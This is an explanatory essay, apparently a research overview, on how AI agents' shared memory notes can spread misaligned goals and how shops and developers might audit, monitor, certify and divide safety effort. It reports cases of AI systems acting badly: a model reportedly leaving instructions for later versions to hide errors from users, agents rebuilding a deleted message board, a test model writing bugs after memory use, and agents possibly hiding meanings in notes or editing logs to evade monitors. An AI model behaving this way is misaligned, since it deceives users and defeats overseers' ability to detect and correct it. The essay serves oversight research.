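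Extra audits would make sense after any change that could alter how the agent uses its notes, such as a new model, a new tool or a second agent with access to the store. Regular audits also require skilled staff, and Redwood Research notes that a developer's auditing team may already be working on the next model.

When a check finds a bad note, the shop can delete it or restore the memory from an earlier date, which is much faster and more predictable than retraining a model. Redwood Research also suggests resetting memories routinely, running some agents without memory, and dividing the store into several independent banks. With ten banks serving equal numbers of agents, a bad note could reach only a tenth of the agents unless it spread another way.

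These measures also remove useful knowledge, because the memory that weakens an agent's refusals may also help it solve problems, as it did in Shao and colleagues' coding experiment.

Deletion also does not show that the problem is gone, as OpenAI found when its agents rebuilt their message board. The shop should watch for deleted ideas that return, and keep a protected copy of the original for investigators to examine.

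### Cost and privacy

Monitoring mostly takes human attention. If each of the 1,006 alarms takes five minutes, reviewing them takes about 84 hours. Spending one minute on every note in the store would take about 1,670 hours. Automated checks use fewer resources, but a check before every action has to run each time a session uses a note, which may be dozens of times for a popular one. That check also slows the agent enough for customers to notice.

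Redwood Research thinks three measures might remove much of the risk with little loss of the agent's capability, if developers implement them well: asking the AI to help find the problem, repeating audits, and using a reviewer without the agent's memory. The staff and computing could still cost a substantial amount.

Privacy is harder, because an agent's notes contain other people's information. The shop's memory store may include customers' addresses and complaints, and perhaps the illness that made someone late with a payment. At the error rates above, a human reviewer would read about 1,000 innocent notes to find 6 bad ones. An automated check that runs on the shop's own computers exposes less, because people see only the notes it flags. For an outside company to do the check, the shop would have to send it the whole memory store.

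Investigators and privacy officers also want different things from old notes. Taylor recommends keeping logs detailed enough to reproduce and investigate worrying behaviour. But a customer who asks the shop to delete their data presumably expects it to disappear from the logs and protected copies too. One compromise is to keep the text of each note for a few months, and a record of only its author, time and later readers for longer. Once the text is deleted, an investigator could still trace how a note spread but might not know its contents.

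The developer often can't do this monitoring for its customers because it may keep no copy of their notes. Not keeping a copy protects their privacy, but it leaves the monitoring to the customers, who may have no one qualified to do it.

### If people can no longer read the memory

Several of these checks work only if people or other models can read what an agent stores. In a May 2026 report, Taylor treats memory design as one of five sources of evidence for oversight and warns of two changes that could undermine it.

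In vector memory, an agent stores information as lists of numbers that the model can use directly. Many of today's stores use such lists only as an index for finding text, which stays readable. A reviewer who opened a vector memory might find 4,000 numbers in place of a sentence about refunds. An activation oracle might help interpret them, though not reliably.

The other is a model that keeps updating its weights while people use it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* gives the example of CodeBot, a programming assistant that learns whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. After six months its weights differ from the ones evaluators tested, and there may be no note to read.

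With a vector memory, the shop could still control who writes to the store, record when it changes, check proposed actions, repeat the audit with the memory loaded and restore an earlier copy. It would lose the check on new notes and would usually have no easy way to find out why the agent's behaviour had changed. Taylor therefore advises developers to preserve text-based memory where possible. Redwood Research agrees that readable memory is easier to audit, but warns that using it may put a developer at a competitive disadvantage and that agents might hide meanings in ordinary text.

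Models' written output already shows signs of becoming less informative. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. An earlier paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that leading models were generally, though not perfectly, monitorable. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening in pre-release tests, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

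OpenAI's researchers expect the trend to continue. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied how well models can reason without writing their reasoning down and how well they can control what they do write. Better text prediction and some changes in architecture improve models' ability to reason without writing, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase their control over what they write. Both abilities are imperfect measures of monitorability, but the findings suggest that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

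This work is mainly about what a model writes while it is reasoning, and stored notes may be more reliable evidence of its plans. A model can reason within a session without writing everything down, but if every session starts afresh and storage holds only text, it can pass information to the next session only by writing it down. Any plan it carries across sessions must therefore appear in the stored text, though perhaps in a form that people find hard to interpret. This advantage would disappear if agents passed information on through vectors or changes to their weights.

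A shop that rents an agent may be unable to find out which kind of memory it uses. UK AISI warns that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) calls for regular public reports, verified by outside evaluators, on how much hidden reasoning or communication a company's models might allow. Ideally, companies would also disclose whether their agents' shared memories consist of internal representations that people can't read. The reports would cover unreleased prototypes at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier.

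## How to divide certification and safety effort between model and documents

A certificate for the shop's agent in June would need evidence from both the developer, which has the weights, and the shop, which has the notes. Engineers who build cars from other companies' components have a similar problem, and some of their methods may apply here.

### Joining the developer's evidence to the shop's

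McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call work on general-purpose models "upstream" safety and the assessment of a particular use "downstream" safety, which is their own background. The same humanoid robot poses different risks in a care home and in a factory. In the care home it touches frail people who may move unexpectedly, so it needs limits on its force. In the factory the people most at risk are maintenance staff, who must be able to switch off its autonomy before they start work.

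Engineers sometimes assess a component before they know where it will be used. ISO 26262, a car-industry standard, calls such a component a "safety element out of context". McDermid and colleagues have found these assessments difficult in practice. One of them advised on an electric motor that could drive a single wheel or a whole axle, and covering every possible arrangement was more complex than analysing one actual design. A model audit is the same kind of assessment, and a language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

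McDermid and colleagues propose a modular safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined environment. One module covers the general model, with evidence from evaluations and from attempts to defeat its safeguards. Another covers the system around the model, including its hazards, monitoring and human oversight. A third module, for a model adapted to one purpose, can sit between them. They include retrieval, in which a model looks up stored text before it answers, in this middle module, so an agent's memory store would probably belong there too.

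The modules have to share assumptions. Suppose the developer shows that the model makes unapproved changes to a live system in at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of sessions, whatever notes of certain tested kinds it reads. The shop then shows that its notes fall outside those kinds in at most a fraction $\delta$ of sessions. The agent's failure rate is at most

$$\delta + (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon.$$

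With $\varepsilon = 0.1\%$ and $\delta = 2\%$, this is about 2.1%. A flawless model would reduce it only to 2%, whereas cutting $\delta$ to 0.2% would reduce it to 0.3%. The developer can't cut $\delta$ that far without the shop's help.

To find notes that break the assumptions, the shop could borrow the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which engineers check each flow in a system against a list of prompt words. Here the flows run from conversation to note and from note to action. Under "omission", the shop might consider a note that leaves out the limits of an owner's permission; under "commission", an approval that nobody gave; under "too much", a rule about small refunds that the agent applies to large ones; and under "other than", a customer's request recorded as the owner's. Engineers have already adapted HAZOP to software and to the vision systems of self-driving cars. McDermid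 and colleagues regard extending it to general-purpose AI as a research problem, and expect it to need automation because there is too much work to do by hand.

### A draft certificate for the shop's agent

This sketch covers the agent that repairs the shop's payment software. All the figures are invented.

| Part | What the certificate states | Evidence | What ends its validity |
|---|---|---|---|
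| Model | Exact version and reasoning setting | Developer's model audit, including tests with notes that encourage unapproved changes | A new version or further training |
| Harness | Standing instructions, memory tool and compaction settings | Tests with the same harness | A change to the instructions or to how memory loads |
| Readable channels | Notes file, program comments, names of saved versions, support tickets | List of the agent's permissions; random-string test from a fresh session | A new place to write, or a second agent with access |
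| Writers | The agent and two engineers; other people's text only with a source label | Records that the harness keeps of each edit | Any other writer |
| Notes | At most 500, each screened before the next session | Measured detection and false-alarm rates; a monthly sample that an engineer reads | More than 500 notes, or the return of a deleted idea |
| Permitted actions | Free use of the test shop; changes to the live shop only with an engineer's approval; no payments | Approval logs and attempts to get round the approval step | A new tool or permission |
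| Result | Unapproved changes to the live shop in fewer than 1 in 200 sessions, for 90 days | 600 test runs on isolated copies of the shop and its memory, without a failure | Day 90, or one confirmed failure |

Six hundred independent runs without a failure put the failure rate below about 0.5% with 95% confidence, but only for the notes and tasks in those runs. The requirements in the rows on writers, notes and channels are meant to keep later notes similar to the tested ones, but they may not, so the shop would have to repeat the runs during the 90 days.

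One failure in 200 sessions is also a weak guarantee by the standards of older industries. McDermid and colleagues mention targets of at most one unsafe failure per million operations or hours. The shop would need about three million runs without a failure to show that by sampling alone. It could more easily limit the harm a failure can do, for instance by keeping the approval step on a computer that the agent can't change.

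The last column follows a proposal in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) that each certificate should list the conditions it rests on, and should lapse or drop to a lower grade when one of those conditions changes materially. One common mistake, which the paper calls "configuration drift", is to keep relying on an audit after the model's system prompt, tools or memory have changed. Another is to assume that a system is safe because each of its components is safe.

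Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has agreed on what counts as a material change in AI, which is a serious problem for notes. If every new line ended the certificate, it would rarely last a day, but if no line could end it, the shop would again be relying on the January audit. Under the draft, the certificate covers a range of permitted notes, so an ordinary progress entry changes nothing, but a note from an unlisted writer means the agent must be reviewed again. Brundage and colleagues also recommend matching the frequency of checks to the speed of change. For the shop, that would mean reviewing the weights at each release and the permissions whenever they change, while screening notes continuously.

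### What the law and developers' reports cover

The EU's AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose AI models and for AI systems. A high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, must pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. Article 43 requires a new assessment after any "substantial modification", even if the same organisation keeps using the system. Recital 128 gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples.

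As an exception, changes to a system that continues to learn in use don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and the original assessment covered them. The recital describes this learning as automatically adapting how the system carries out its functions. An agent that follows its own notes arguably does that, although its weights stay the same. If the exception applies to notes, a provider could fairly easily satisfy it with a fixed form like the one with 108 possible states, but probably couldn't determine the contents of a free-form file in advance. The shop's repair agent probably isn't high-risk, so the shop wouldn't have to certify anything under these rules.

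Developers still mostly apply their own safety procedures to models rather than whole systems. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written with EU and California law in mind, applies its risk process to "covered models" that the company has deployed externally, and in some cases to internal ones. Guidance on testing has moved further towards covering whole systems. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that reports describe the model, its reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards. The playbook's definition of a harness includes memory.

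The playbook mainly warns that a poor harness makes a model look less capable than it is. GPT-5.5, for example, did better on long cybersecurity exercises when the harness used compaction. A footnote leaves open how outsiders should evaluate misalignment, and says that harnesses for longer tasks may change the unintended behaviour evaluators need to look for. OpenAI later found a more than hundredfold difference of this kind in its own ExploitGym experiments, which makes the open question important.

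Some assessments already cover more than one model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whole companies, including how they use and monitor AI internally, and METR plans to repeat the assessment periodically instead of waiting for releases. Anthropic's August report covers February to July. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the report's risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low". METR's reviewers agreed with "low" but doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Both assessments can cover the notes that a company's agents leave on its own systems, but neither certifies a customer's memory store.

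### What embedded assessors can see

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic can't veto their findings, though it can require narrow redactions. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. The restriction on customer data protects people like the shop's customers, but because of it even these assessors can't compare the notes in Anthropic's tests with the notes that customers' agents accumulate.

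OpenAI followed in November with narrower agreements. The blogger Zvi quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months examining claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting oversight and that models have not attempted subversion in internal use. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with access to training and monitoring records. The research lab Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment evaluations. Another lab, Goodfire, will analyse models' internals, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

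Apollo and METR could well come across notes that agents wrote for one another, since OpenAI's message boards grew out of training. But Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx was thinking of messages between employees, but Redwood Research lists Slack workspaces and shared code among the places where agents might in effect keep long-term memory. If OpenAI's agents post on Slack, the assessors can't see those messages either. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

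### The case for starting with the model

An improvement to the weights reaches every customer who uses them. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a limited audit lasting from a few weeks to a few months costs \$300,000 to \$600,000. The midpoint, \$450,000, comes to \$45 per shop if spread over 10,000 shops. Now suppose each shop has 5,000 notes, a check flags 1% of them, and an employee paid \$50 an hour spends five minutes on each flagged note. The review would take about four hours and cost about \$200 per shop, or \$2 million in total.

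The comparison favors the audit in two ways. An audit only finds problems, and retraining the model to fix them costs extra. Deeper audits also cost more, and Brundage and colleagues put those that last several months and look beyond a single system at \$1 million or more, and continuous ones at several million dollars a year. A developer can build a note checker once and ship it with the harness, so shops would share that cost too, though they would still have to judge the alarms themselves.

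A trained aim can also cause failures everywhere at once. Suppose a model used by 10,000 shops has a 1% chance of having a dangerous trained aim, and each shop has a separate 3% chance of a serious failure caused by a bad note. On average, the notes cause about 300 failures and the trained aim only 100, but the aim could make all 10,000 shops fail together. McDermid and colleagues raise the same worry about the booking systems for every form of transport failing in the same way at once. Someone mainly concerned about catastrophe so has a good reason to start with the weights. That reason is weaker where thousands of agents share a memory, because one bad note can then spread widely too, as it did at OpenAI.

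The model writes some of the notes, so their content depends partly on its weights. OpenAI reportedly found that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol left instructions for later versions to hide errors from users. Deleting such instructions one at a time would be a poor substitute for training the model not to write them.

### The case for starting with the documents

Correcting a note is much quicker than retraining a model, and the shop can do it without the developer's permission. The shop also knows things that no developer does, such as which customer is entitled to a refund. A reviewer of the documents can also look across many sessions. Narayanan and Kapoor's AI as Normal Technology similarly argues that detecting misuse afterwards is easier than having the model judge each request, because an analyst can consider hundreds of queries from one account together.

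The essay also describes an incentive to neglect this work. If safety were a property of the model, companies could decide confidently whether to release it, and it would be fairly clear when they were liable. Defences outside the model shift costs to others, in this case the shops. If a developer released a model that relied too readily on its notes, a shop could reasonably object to spending \$200 a year on checking to compensate.

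Reading more documents is harder than the arithmetic about alarms implies. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside reviewers of the Hugging Face attack, later described the output of the AI agents that read transcripts for the reviewers as "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Those transcripts were unusually dense, and a small shop's notes should be easier to read. But if the checker is unreliable, giving it more documents achieves little.

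### Whether documents are still neglected

In 2025 Redwood Research called the spread of misaligned values through memory "highly under-investigated" compared with scheming that arises in training, which dozens or hundreds of researchers were studying. Redwood knew of no frontier company that had addressed spread through memory in its safety policies or research, but it expected this to change once long-term memory became more central to how people use AI.

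The division of effort has changed. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and a later Anthropic risk assessment both have a section, under the same heading, on constraints on the propagation of complex plans. Anthropic also trained a model whose bad behaviour depended on a history of memory use, then tested its auditors on that model. Most of the experiments on agents' notes described earlier, including those by Das, Liang, Zhan and their colleagues, date from 2026. Monitoring has also expanded. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes extending offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents. In October METR published the results of three weeks of attacks on OpenAI's internal monitoring system, which exposed several new vulnerabilities.

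Redwood's claim is no longer true as stated, though documents probably still get far less effort than models. The remaining gaps are fairly specific. Researchers have not followed a trained aim through a long series of notes, and there is little public evidence about how often bad notes arise in ordinary use. Neglect alone would not justify filling them. Redwood thought research might be more productive later, once it was clearer what form the memories would take. Text files are now in everyday use as memory, which weakens that reason for waiting.

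Some work on models also helps with documents. Redwood's examples are honesty training, interpretability and AI control, meaning safeguards designed to hold even if the model works against them. Redwood reasons that safeguards able to contain a model that schemes from the start would also handle one gradually corrupted by its notes. Spending on control is therefore hard to assign to either models or documents alone, and counting it only as work on models would exaggerate how neglected documents are.

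### Whether the two checks fail together

Using both a weight audit and a document check is most valuable if each catches what the other misses. Suppose the audit misses 20% of the unwanted aims that would show up in a model's notes, and the document check misses 40%. If the misses are independent, 8% of those aims get past both checks. If every aim that gets past the audit also gets past the document check, 20% get past both, and the document check catches nothing the audit missed.

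Safety engineers call the simultaneous failure of separate parts in the same way a common mode failure. McDermid and colleagues warn that two models trained on the same data will probably have similar limitations, and that using one AI to vouch for another is especially prone to this. Developers train on much of the same text, so even a note checker from a different developer may help less than the shop hopes. A rule that no note can authorise a payment would fail for quite different reasons than a model would.

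The checks can also share a weakness if they rely on the same logs. METR argued in October 2026 that developers should treat the tools that record agents' actions as critical to security, because AI systems may cover up evidence of misbehaviour. If an agent can edit the logs, it can mislead both an auditor who studies past runs and a reviewer who traces a note.

Anthropic's auditors missed the model that wrote bugs after repeated use of a memory file, but the company's monitoring of models in use caught the behaviour. This shows that auditing and monitoring don't always miss the same problems, though it was a single exercise and the monitoring covered what the model did as well as what it stored.

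### A small model of the choice

Let $W$ be the chance that trained aims alone cause a serious failure in one shop in a year. Let $a$ be the chance that somebody or something writes a bad note, $b$ the chance that the note survives checking, and $c$ the chance that a later session acts on it. If failures of both kinds are rare enough to add, the risk is approximately

$$R = W + abc.$$

If $W = 0.01$, $a = 0.1$, $b = 0.5$ and $c = 0.6$, then $R = 0.01 + 0.03 = 0.04$. Better checking that halves $b$ lowers $R$ by 0.015. Training that halves both $c$ and $W$ lowers it by 0.02, with 0.015 from notes and 0.005 from trained aims. If the two take the same effort, training is the better choice.

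The cost at which the choice changes has a simple form. Training saves $(W + abc)/2$ and checking saves $abc/2$, so training gives more safety for the money as long as it costs less than

$$1 + \frac{W}{abc}$$

times as much as checking. With the figures above, that is 1.33 times. A larger $a$ brings the limit closer to 1:

| Chance of a bad note, $a$ | Risk now | Saved by halving $b$ | Saved by halving $c$ and $W$ | Most that training can cost, relative to checking |
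|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.013 | 0.0015 | 0.0065 | 4.33 times |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.015 | 0.02 | 1.33 times |
| 0.4 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.065 | 1.08 times |

If training costs 1.2 times as much as checking, training is better value when $a$ is 0.1 but not when $a$ is 0.4. A shop that lets customers' messages into the notes file might have the higher $a$. It could also keep those messages out, which reduces $a$ and may cost less than either training or checking.

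The number of shops matters even more. Suppose better checking costs each shop \$200 a year. With $a = 0.1$ and 10,000 shops, a year's protection from training is the better value if it costs less than

$$1.33 \times 10{,}000 \times \$200 \approx \$2.7 \text{ million}.$$

With 100 shops, the limit is only about \$27,000. A developer with a popular model should therefore usually improve the model first, while a company that runs a specialised model for a few clients may do better to check those clients' documents.

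The figures are invented, and $W$ is the least certain. If $W$ were 0.1 instead of 0.01, training would save 0.065, while checking would still save only 0.015. An audit doesn't lower $W$ by itself, but it can show a developer whether $W$ is closer to 0.01 or 0.1. That information is a good part of the case for auditing models first, and the case is stronger for audits that would detect a high $W$.

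The model also treats $b$ and $c$ as separate, which overstates the benefit of checking. Suppose half of the bad notes that now get through are obvious and the agent acts on 30% of them, while the other half are subtle and it acts on 90%. The average is the 60% assumed above. A better checker that catches all the obvious notes halves $b$, but only subtle ones remain, so $c$ rises to 0.9. The risk from notes falls from 0.03 to 0.0225, a saving of 0.0075, which is half of what the simple calculation gives. In the test by Das and colleagues, a check of stored notes was much better at stopping plainly harmful aims than subtle ones.

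The formula can understate or overstate the benefit of training, depending on how the training works. If training also makes the model less likely to write bad notes, it reduces $a$ and saves more than 0.02. But if it lowers $c$ by making the model distrust all its notes, the agent loses some of the benefit of having a memory, a loss the formula doesn't count.

Doing both reduces the risk from 0.04 to

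$$0.005 + 0.1 \times 0.25 \times 0.3 = 0.0125.$$

Together, the two measures give a reduction of 0.0275, less than the 0.035 sum of their separate reductions. After the training, better checking has fewer dangerous notes left to work on, so it gives a reduction of 0.0075 instead of 0.015. That may still be worth \$200 to a shop that handles large payments, but not to one whose agent can only suggest changes for an engineer to make.

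The shop can't train the model, but it can choose a different one. This may be the easiest way to reduce its risk, since models given the same notes differ so widely. If another model acted on 10% of bad notes instead of 60%, with the same $W$, the shop's risk would fall from 0.04 to 0.015, a larger reduction than either halving $b$ or the training would give. To choose, the shop would need developers or outside auditors to publish how often each model acts on each kind of bad note. An audit that starts every test with an empty memory can't measure this.
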